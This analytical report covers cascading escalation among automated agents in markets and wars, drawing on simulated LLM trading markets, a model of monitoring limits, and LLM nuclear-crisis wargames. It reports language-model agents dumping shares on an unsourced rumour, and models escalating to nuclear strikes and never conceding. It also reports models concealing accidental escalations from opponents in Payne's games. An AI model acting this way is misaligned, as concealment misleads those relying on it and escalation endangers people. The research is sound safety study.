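The number of holders enters through R. Suppose every holder's agent can observe every action by the others, and each has a 2% chance of reacting to it with an action of its own:

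| Holders | R | Average actions from one trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 52 | 1.02 | Grows without limit |

Adding two holders turns a cascade that dies out into one that can keep growing, even though no agent has become more aggressive. The 2% figure is invented, and real agents observe only some of the others. Growth also eventually stops, because the agents run out of targets or someone cuts the connection. But R depends on both how each agent behaves and how many agents can react to an action, and no holder controls that number.

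The mutual fund's 9% rule could have produced a loop of this kind. If selling one contract caused m contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would respond by selling another 0.09m contracts. On its own, this loop has a ratio above one if m is more than about 11. The regulators' figures are not enough to determine m, because much of that afternoon's trading had other causes. The program also had a fixed amount to sell, so the loop would have ended eventually.

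### How close markets come to one

Researchers have tried to measure R in markets by fitting a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. In this model, R is the share of events that earlier events trigger. The rest have outside causes, such as news.

Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied the model to price changes in the E-mini in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2012). They estimated that R rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 after 2007. On average, one outside event would lead to fewer than one and a half price changes at the earlier value and more than three at the later one. R rose as automated trading spread, which suggested that machines had made the market more reactive.

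Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disagreed in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2013). They studied the same contract but allowed an event's influence to fade much more slowly, over days as well as seconds. With this change, they found that R was close to one throughout the period from 1998 to 2011. Automation had made the reactions faster without increasing their number.

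Filimonov and Sornette replied that this kind of estimate can be badly misleading. If trading has quiet and busy periods for outside reasons, a busy period can look like a chain reaction in the model, and the estimated R can be near one when the true figure is zero. This is a general problem, because traders who respond to the same announcement produce much the same pattern of trades as traders who respond to one another.

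Because of this dispute, there is no reliable estimate of R, even for one of the most closely recorded markets in the world. Anyone estimating R for software agents on an open network would have the same problem and far worse records.

### Many exchanges and no common halt

The E-mini trades on one exchange, so one safeguard could pause all trading in it. Cryptocurrencies trade on many exchanges in different countries, and no authority can pause trading on all of them. On 10 October 2025, President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Within about a day, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of their customers' positions, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

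Most of these customers had made bets several times larger than the money they put down. When a customer's loss is about to exceed their deposit, the exchange's software closes the position, a step called *liquidation*. If the customer had bet that the price would rise, the software sells. The sale pushes the price down, which can exhaust another customer's deposit and force another sale. Traders who buy at the lower price and sell on other exchanges then push the price down there too, where different software applies the same kind of rule.

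We cannot tell from the total how much of the selling was a cascade. If every $1 million of forced sales set off another $800,000, R was 0.8 and the tariff news directly caused $3.8 billion of the $19 billion. If R was 0.5, the news directly caused half. The selling ended without a common halt because it had to stop once the most exposed positions were gone. A cascade among many holders can end on its own in this way, but only after it has destroyed most of what it can.

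If an exchange halts trading on its own, its customers cannot sell or reduce their bets while prices keep falling elsewhere, and the exchange might be left with losses larger than their deposits. Each exchange therefore has a reason to keep trading unless the others stop too.

### A simulated market of language-model agents

Older trading programs react mainly to prices and volumes. Agents built on language models also read the news, so one false report can reach many of them at once. To test what this could do to a market, Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade, then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that made each kind of decision as often as the models did.

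The models were gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each received 108 market descriptions three times. Every description included recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. When the report was included, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale was of all 300 shares.

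Without the report, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its holding had already lost money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its holding was losing money.

Some of the models' apparent scepticism came from memorising a past event. Wang and Saxena showed them a false message that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. When the message named Barack Obama, Gemini usually identified the hoax and sold in 28% of cases. Gemini's selling rate rose to 96% when they replaced his name with "the President".

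In the simulated market, one stock worth $100 a share trades for an hour. Ordinary traders buy when the price is below $100, and they buy faster the further it falls. Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, the time one published trading system took to reach a decision. The agents do not all decide at the same moment. Wang and Saxena ran the simulation 50 times at each setting and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

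The false report had almost no effect on a market without agents. When 100 DeepSeek agents were trading, it caused a flash crash in one of the 50 runs. The share of runs that crashed rose to 30% when there were 150 agents and to 92% when there were 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents used. The average fall with 400 agents was about 9.6%.

Those 400 agents owned 120,000 shares between them. In another test, a single trader sold the same number over ten minutes and the price fell by only 2.6%. The agents pushed the price down much further because their orders arrived within four minutes, faster than ordinary traders could buy.

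This crash was mostly a correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once, rather than a cascade. Luna ignored price changes when there was no news, but once there were 300 Luna agents, they caused the crash as reliably as the others did. They were reacting to the report and hardly at all to one another's sales. A group of agents can therefore do serious harm with a branching ratio near zero if one event triggers all of them.

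Wang and Saxena found a cascade when they removed the false report and instead used a large seller, modelled on the one in 2010, to start a crash. The seller pushed the price down by 9.2%. The fall reached 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market and 23.7% with 800. Each sale lowered the price, which left other agents with losses and made them more likely to sell. Luna's agents did not deepen the fall, and 400 Gemini agents deepened it only to 10.8%.

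When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the price fall grew from 17.3% to 35.9%. In the simple formula, speed changes how quickly a cascade unfolds but does not change R. Here it also made the cascade stronger, because the agents could react several times before ordinary traders had bought what the first agents sold. The size of the fall therefore depended on how fast the agents were relative to the buyers who steadied the price.

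### Why the exchange pause missed the crash

After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share that moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later adopted a more refined rule called *Limit Up-Limit Down*. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

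With this rule in place, trading never paused in 300 runs of the false report, which used 200 or 400 agents of each model. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell with the price and lowered the limit. When the crash came from outside, trading paused about twice per run, but DeepSeek's agents still deepened the fall.

Wang and Saxena also tried two controls that work outside the language model. A fast halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without asking the model. A hard limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. The average deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents were:

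| Market | False report | Ordinary large sale | Crash from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents, exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents, fast halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents, fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With both controls, no false report caused a flash crash and the agents no longer deepened the fall from outside.

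Whether a cascade spreads depends heavily on what agents do when they reach their limits. Many investors use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the price has fallen by a set amount. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, and their sales did the same to the next. Both rules look like sensible protection to the investor who sets them, but the hard limit breaks this chain because an agent that reaches it stops trading instead of selling.

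The controls did little harm in this market. In an hour without a shock, the fast halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A halt could also keep investors from selling when bad news is true, so Wang and Saxena tested a real 8% loss in the share's value. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and those that sold near the bottom lost more than they would have by holding on. With the controls, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

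Using different models gave limited protection. When the agents were an equal mixture of all three models, the false report still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400, because all three sell on bad news. The mixture did reduce how much the outside crash deepened, from 17.3% to 12.8%. Variety helps when the models react differently to the trigger, but a holder may not know in advance whether they will.

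Irregular timing helped more. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did in 97%. Giving the agents different investing styles reduced crashes to 4% of runs with 200 agents, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time. Most of these changes raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash but don't remove the danger.

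The simulated crashes may be too mild, because the simulation's ordinary traders know that the share is worth $100 and never stop buying. In 2010, many real buyers did not know what was happening and left the market. The simulation may also make crashes too easy to start, because its market is small and several hundred agents holding equal amounts of the same share may be unusual. The number of agents needed to crash a market grows roughly in proportion to its depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough, which is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026.

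### What the mathematics implies for containment

The formula for R treats all agents alike. Nagaraj and Lee also model cascades with a Hawkes process, but their agents affect one another to different degrees. A single number, the *spectral radius*, again determines whether a cascade dies out. It is the factor by which activity eventually multiplies from one round to the next, taking into account all the links between agents.

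An example shows why this matters when the agents belong to different holders. Suppose each action by the port's agents sets off an average of 0.5 further actions by the port's own agents and 0.6 by the shipping company's, and vice versa. If either holder tests its agents alone, it correctly measures a ratio of 0.5 and expects an incident to end after an average of two actions. But when the two groups are connected, each action sets off an average of 1.1 more, so an incident can keep growing, which neither test would detect.

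Nagaraj and Lee add two ways agents can spread harm without sharing a technical fault. First, if agents defer to one another's judgement, one agent's mistake makes the others more likely to make the same mistake. If they defer more under stress, they begin to fail together even without a shock that hits them all at once. Second, a compromised agent may use ordinary messages to persuade others to act wrongly. If persuasion alone is contagious enough, separating the holders' networks won't contain the spread.

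Their strongest result is a proof that, in their model, a holder's use of monitoring or automatic halts while its agents run does not change the chance that irreversible harm eventually occurs. Only measures taken beforehand, such as removing an agent's ability to take the harmful action, can lower that chance. Adding monitors also stops helping beyond a certain point, for much the same reason that adding agents that share a model does not average out the model's faults.

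The proof assumes that nothing the monitors do can affect when the irreversible action happens, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. The theorem does not contradict Wang and Saxena's finding that halts work, because a price fall consists of many sales and a halt can prevent the later ones. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges could also cancel the worst trades. The theorem applies where the first action does the lasting damage, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a port's records. A halt one second later is too late to prevent the deletion, but withholding permission to delete records prevents it however fast the agent acts.

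## Accidental escalation and the limits of the market comparison

By analogy with a market crash, a war could start through a series of small automatic steps, each reasonable by itself. Real conflicts support parts of this idea, but conflicts differ from markets in what keeps a chain of reactions going and in who can stop it.

### Accidents, surprises and choices

In deliberate escalation, a side chooses to raise the level of a conflict and accepts the reaction it expects. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody intended, while inadvertent escalation begins with an intended act that provokes an unforeseen reaction.

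In July 1988 the USS Vincennes accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Forge, an Australian military education site, blames the ship's automated combat system for mistaking the airliner for an attacking fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues blame the crew for rejecting a correct identification. Iran's leaders thought the attack was deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to fight America. But Iran did not widen its war with Iraq, and about two weeks later it agreed to a ceasefire.

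In June 2019 Iran deliberately shot down a Global Hawk, an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, apparently expecting little reaction because nobody was on board. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, called it off less than an hour before it was due, and had American forces launch cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. This was inadvertent escalation, because the Iranian commanders had misjudged the effect of their act.

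In February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Its leaders thought this would not deter further flights, so they deliberately escalated by bombing the base the drone had come from.

### The argument in four premises

Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, applies Scharre's idea of a flash war to nuclear forces. One country's warning software mistakes a rival's moves for signs of an imminent attack, and other computers order preparations to retaliate. The rival's software detects these preparations and orders its own, and the cycle ends in nuclear war. In general form, the argument has four premises:

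1. Autonomous agents will misread some events as attacks and act on them.
2. The rival's agents will answer before anyone finds the error.
3. Each answer will provoke at least one more, on average.
4. People will be unable to stop the exchange in time.

Suppose agents act on 1,000 misread events a year, and in 100 of these cases the other side's agents respond before anyone notices the mistake. If the branching ratio is 1.1, about 18 of those 100 chains keep growing. If people stop half of those, nine continue to escalate. Halving the number of misread events would halve that figure. But if the branching ratio falls to 0.9, every chain ends without intervention, after about ten actions on average. The third premise is therefore the most important, and it is also the hardest to test.

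### How machines misread events

The first premise has good evidence behind it. In September 1983, for example, Stanislav Petrov rejected a false Soviet missile warning after checking with ground radar stations. US-Soviet relations were already tense. *Army of None*, Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a commercial airliner on 1 September, and that earlier that year President Reagan had announced a missile shield that threatened to upset the nuclear balance.

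A program can easily be written to wait until a radar confirms what a satellite reports, so Klare is only partly right to conclude that machines are not capable of doubts like Petrov's. It is harder to give a program Petrov's sense of how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 90% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 10,000, an alarm has about an 8% chance of being real. If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to one in 100, the same alarm has a 90% chance of being real. Software with a fixed rule would treat the two alarms alike, while software that adjusted its estimate to the crisis would be most likely to treat an alarm as real at the most dangerous time.

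Petrov's job was to report, so even if he had confirmed the attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. Horowitz also points out that the false alarm had nothing to do with machine learning. The case shows that an automatic warning can be badly wrong and that a person with several minutes and a second source of information can catch the mistake, but it does not show how often either happens.

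During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, and nobody caught the mistakes in time. In March, one battery took a British Tornado jet for a missile aimed at its radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. In early April, another took a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The first battery's crew approved the launch, but automation bias made their approval a weak check. *Army of None* recounts that the second battery was in automatic mode and fired once its launchers were ready, without anyone making a final decision to shoot.

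Machines can also make such mistakes in large numbers. The Forge describes reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham on Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza. Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, and the system's error rate was as high as 10%. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake.

### Why most errors get no automatic answer

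None of these errors led to an exchange between machines. The Patriots shot down friendly aircraft, and no British or American system was set to fire back at an American battery. The closest case came between the two shootdowns, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange went no further. Both sides belonged to one coalition, whose commanders could tell everyone involved what had happened. In Gaza, the people whom Lavender wrongly listed had no autonomous weapons to fire back with.

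The second premise holds only if the injured side has given its agents permission to retaliate. Most military systems that work at machine speed have a narrower task. An interceptor destroys an incoming missile but does not attack the ship that launched it, so the other side has less to retaliate for. According to a Japanese study of autonomous weapons for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, such defences therefore carry less risk of escalation than offensive systems, although they can still shoot down a civilian aircraft by mistake.

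Automatic retaliation is most likely in computer networks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites MonsterMind as evidence that governments are willing to allow it. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind to detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure without human help. Edward Snowden, who revealed the system, said it could also have struck back. The leak is evidence of a plan from more than a decade ago and does not establish that any government has used such a system. But even blocking can provoke a response. In the nine-second exchange between the port and the shipping company, the company's agent cut off access to protect itself, and the port's agent mistook the resulting outage for an attack.

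### What keeps an exchange going

The Israeli strike of February 2018 was part of a longer exchange. During the attack on the base in Syria, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened to calm it.

This episode shows how additional holders can affect escalation, although it was not a flash war, because people ordered the main steps. The dispute began between Israel and Iran. Syria's involvement added a step that neither had planned, and Russia, which had influence in Syria and could talk to Israel, restrained the escalation. A chain of escalation among several holders can therefore run longer than it would between two, or stop sooner, depending on who the others are.

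Replacing crews with machines also has mixed effects. The Forge cites war games and surveys by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which the loss of a drone led to milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Milder retaliation lowers the branching ratio. But The Forge argues that commanders take more risks when no lives are at stake, as Iran's did in shooting down the Global Hawk. A Russian pilot took a similar risk in 2023, when his fighter hit an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea as he tried to dump fuel on its sensors.

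Suppose crewed patrols cause ten incidents a year and each hostile act leads to 0.5 more on average, for a total of 20 hostile acts. Drones might cut that average to 0.2 while bolder commanders cause 30 incidents. The total would then rise to about 38 acts, although each chain would be shorter and less likely to run out of control. The Forge's cases are good evidence that people take such risks with drones, but not that the extra incidents outweigh the milder reactions, because the article selected incidents that had escalated and did not count the many that nobody answered.

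Machines may also misread attempts to calm a crisis. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, considers a side that slows its attacks to signal restraint or leave room for talks. Weapons programmed to take every tactical opportunity might respond to the lull by advancing. They might also respond to a show of resolve as if it were preparation for an attack. Either error would raise the branching ratio, even though the same signal would have lowered it between human commanders.

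### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that explored how these effects might combine. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead researcher, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

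In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's study, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI system that advised its commanders. The attack did little harm because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

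China next tried a limited blockade of Japan. On the advice of its AI, it sent one destroyer to close one port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

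These were the first deaths in the game, and Wong recalls, "It was a different game after that." Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another while nobody cared. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, China declared victory, and the game ended. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

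RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong says that the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage. But misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The Americans could not interpret the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. The allies decided to sink the submarine after considering what China had done. The game therefore supports the fear of inadvertent escalation better than the fear of a flash war.

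RAND attributes the result to where each side put its people. Japan and the United States mostly let people make decisions and exposed machines to attack, so mistakes were less likely and losses gave less reason for revenge. China relied more on machines for decisions while its crews remained exposed, which increased both risks. The allies' arrangement was safer, but it left them reacting to China's moves. A government that considered only the military lesson of the game might decide to delegate more decisions to machines.

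A single wargame cannot show how likely any of this is. Different players might have ignored the cargo ship or stopped after the submarine, and nobody played the same scenario without autonomous weapons for comparison. The game also used no real weapons, so people had to imagine how the machines would behave.

### Whether people can stop it in time

People did stop several of the real exchanges, but they had minutes or hours to do it. Trump cancelled the strike on Iran, Russia intervened in 2018, and Petrov rejected the warning. Klare puts the time for assessing a warning of intercontinental missiles at up to 30 minutes, but new hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could arrive from shorter distances in as little as five minutes.

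More time helps only if people use it to check the information they receive. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a hypothetical AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that connects Poland to Lithuania, and offers commanders a list of responses. With minutes to act and no way to verify the report, they might approve what the system recommends. Human involvement would then delay escalation without preventing it. Frightened people can even speed up escalation, as investors sped up the 2010 flash crash by joining the selling.

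Stopping an exchange also usually requires both sides to act. A port manager who notices a runaway exchange can switch off the port's agent within a minute, but the shipping company's agent may keep attacking. He needs a counterpart at the company who is awake, has the same authority and believes him. If the exchange has drawn in ten other holders, he may need such a counterpart at each. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for fights that last seconds, and more so when many holders take part, but it is weak for crises in which leaders have hours to act and can telephone each other.

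### The record up to December 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented clash, including in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, in which autonomous weapons on opposing sides escalated a conflict without orders. The Forge looked for real cases of escalation through automation, but in all those it offers, people chose to launch, shoot or retaliate. The closest to a cycle of errors, also under human control, came during the 44-day war between Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2020. Azerbaijani drone operators, who had a narrow camera view and too much data, hit civilian areas, and both sides then struck each other's towns.

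The lack of a known case is only modest evidence of safety. Armed forces rarely publish the records that would show whether a person or a program chose a target. Accidental escalation is also hard to detect during a war, because each side is already trying to destroy the other's forces. If a drone over Ukraine attacked the wrong vehicle and an automatic gun fired back, the incident would go unnoticed among thousands of intended attacks. It would stand out only if it crossed a recognised limit, for example by hitting a country that was not at war.

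There is even less evidence for nuclear forces, where states have barely begun to use modern AI. So the first premise is based on real incidents, but support for the idea that automatic responses would multiply comes mainly from wargames, models and the comparison with markets.

### What markets have that wars lack

The market comparison is most misleading about how a cascade ends. Nobody in combat can impose a halt on everyone, so a holder that pauses alone gives its rival time to attack unopposed and, in the simple first-strike game, risks the largest of the three losses. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that even a pause both sides had agreed on in advance could favour an aggressor that avoided triggering it until it had won what it wanted.

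Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash, but a government cannot undo the sinking of a ship. Irreversible damage gives the victim a reason to keep fighting even after everyone has learned that the first shot was a mistake. Falling prices eventually attract buyers, who push them up again, but wars have no equally dependable corrective. A weakened country may attract help from allies or another attacker. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) warns that wars could become harder to end as well as to control if combat outpaced people and armed forces had to hand operations over to machines.

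### What wars have that markets lack

Wars also have physical limits that markets don't. Knight Capital's software could keep making about 1,500 trades a second because each order cost almost nothing to send. An explosive drone has to fly to its target and can usually be used only once, and a warship that has fired its missiles normally has to return to port for more. An exchange of fire therefore slows down as weapons run out, unless other forces join in.

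Political limits can also interrupt a chain. Schelling and the political scientist Richard Smoke argued that opponents often recognise boundaries they have never agreed on, such as a border or the first use of a new kind of weapon. Leaders notice when they are about to cross such a boundary, but software detects it only if someone has included it in the software's instructions. But crossing a boundary can make the next reaction much larger, as the first deaths did in RAND's game.

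Traders and governments also have different motives. A trader who sells into a falling market loses little by being wrong and may lose a great deal by waiting. Most governments lose heavily from an unwanted war, so they have a reason to look for an excuse to stop. In 2019, Trump had a lawful order ready to carry out but called it off because he judged the response out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

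Another difference is that traders all react to the same price, whereas a drone reacts mostly to what is near it, so an exchange of fire in one strait does not automatically set off every drone in the region. Armed forces are weakening this separation by connecting their sensors and weapons. Klare describes the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme, which is meant to collect data from all the services and recommend responses. In a September 2020 test, software interpreted reports of a threat, chose a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile. Such a network helps commanders, but it also lets one false report reach many weapons at once, much as a false news report reached every trading agent in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

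### Where a cascade is most likely

A flash war is most plausible where the pace of fighting depends more on how long decisions take than on how long weapons take to arrive, because delegating decisions to autonomous agents then speeds up the whole exchange. Where weapons take half an hour to arrive, an instant decision saves little time.

| Setting | What sets the pace | What tends to end the chain | Risk of a cascade |
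|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks between software agents | Decisions, since commands arrive almost at once | Lost access, disconnection or a lack of targets | Highest |
| Armed drones at close range | Decisions, then a flight of seconds or minutes | Drones and ammunition run out | High, but mostly local |
| Missile defence | The incoming weapon, which may leave seconds to decide | The interceptor hits no one | Moderate, and higher if it hits a crewed aircraft |
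| Long-range nuclear missiles | Flight time of up to 30 minutes | Other sensors and leaders' decisions | Lowest |

Software agents meet most of the conditions for a cascade. They can act again immediately, each action uses few resources, and a harmless scan can look like the start of an attack. Backups may limit the damage, but they do not make a long exchange less likely. Drone swarms at close range are the next most prone to cascades, because waiting for a person to decide is too dangerous for either side once shooting seems to have begun. The swarms would probably destroy each other before the fighting spread, but their governments would then have to decide how to respond.

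Missile defence requires very fast decisions, but they usually provoke fewer responses from the other side. A false alarm may waste an interceptor over empty sea. The danger is that a system could repeat the error of the Patriot batteries that fired on allied aircraft, but hit a rival's aircraft instead.

Nuclear forces are the least likely setting for a machine-speed exchange because launching quickly gains so little. If a warning shows only a few incoming missiles, a government has good reason to wait and keep the war small. If it shows an attempt to destroy the whole arsenal, faster retaliation matters only if the attack would otherwise destroy the weapons or the communication links needed to order their use. A state with missiles safely hidden in submarines can wait for the first impact, so it need not risk retaliating against a false alarm. This reasoning is weaker for a state with a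 small or exposed arsenal.

A fast conventional or cyber conflict could still lead to a slow nuclear one. Many countries use the same radars and communications for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack aimed at the conventional forces can look like an attack on the nuclear ones. Laird imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030 in which NATO uses autonomous swarms to suppress Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO means only to expel an invading army, but Moscow sees its nuclear forces quickly losing the networks they depend on, and fears that it must use its nuclear weapons while it can. The swarms would have followed their orders correctly, and Russia's leaders would make the nuclear decision themselves, with less time and worse information than in a slower war.

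## How language models behave in simulated crises

How agents respond to hostile or ambiguous acts partly determines whether a misread event grows into a longer exchange. Researchers can test these responses by having language models play rival governments in a fictional crisis. Most of these games involve armies and nuclear weapons rather than port networks, but many software agents run on the same models.

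### Eight nations run by one model

An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), put eight fictional nations in a turn-based game. Copies of a single model ran all eight nations in each simulation, and the researchers compared five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Some simulations started calmly and others with an invasion or a cyberattack, and on each of 14 simulated days every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern.

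Of the five models tested in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Base made the most escalatory decisions. It was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers now give most commercial models this kind of training. GPT-4-Base may be a better guide to open-weight models whose users have removed the safeguards, though the experiment did not test such a model.

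Elbaum and Panter rebuilt the game to see whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They chose a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, because they expected its limited safety training to make it hard to restrain. Lowering its *temperature*, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling each nation to write private notes on de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. The nations still became more aggressive over the two weeks, but less than they did without these changes.

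Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one model and ten runs of each version. They also gave all eight nations the same calming instruction, but a real nation cannot write its rivals' instructions. The test does not show how one restrained nation would fare among seven unrestrained ones.

### Payne's nuclear crises

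In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 two-player games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. In each game, the players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options described only in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A score of 0 meant a return to pre-crisis positions, 125 was the first nuclear warning and 450 the first nuclear strike. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory,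 and a lead of five points won the game.

The models crossed the main nuclear thresholds in these shares of their games:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

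Signalling includes steps such as moving nuclear weapons forward, so the first column does not mean that anyone fired one. The second column may overstate actual nuclear use because it covers every action scored at 450 or more, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats.

The models did not always act as they had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements about 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's less serious actions mostly matched its announcements, but 60% to 70% of its more serious ones went further than it had announced. Extreme actions, those scored 450 or more, rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases.

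### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and GPT-5.2 was restrained in them. Its median peak escalation level was 175, and it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games. It lost all four of these games it played against other models, which learned that they could escalate without much response. This is some evidence that one side's restraint can invite escalation, a question Elbaum and Panter left open.

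In the twelve games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level was 900. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games and won six. Claude's median stayed near 850 with or without a deadline.

The deadlines may not have caused this change, because Payne built them into particular scenarios that also had different stakes. In one, players read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. In Schelling's model, such a briefing would make both the chance of attack and the loss from waiting very high, so a language model that struck may simply have been following the briefing. In another scenario, players read that defeat would destroy their government and that they had to consider all options.

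A contest over mineral rights that expired after 15 turns is a better test because nobody's survival was at risk. GPT-5.2 peaked between 450 and 725 in its two games of this contest, compared with 125 to 450 in its games without a deadline. But whoever held more territory at the end won all the minerals, and two games are too few to separate the effect of that rule from that of the deadline.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving way, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring probably contributed, since a concession tended to give the opponent territory and a peaceful settlement earned neither side anything.

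### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne also tested how the models handled accidents. Each action of 125 or more had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. Only the side whose action went further knew that it was an accident.

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponents about an accident, although the instructions suggested considering it. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and some models planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given them.

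Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from this rule. In one it had chosen a final nuclear warning (scored at 950), and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes (725) that it had described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, which it did by the fourth turn of the scenario that urged players to strike first.

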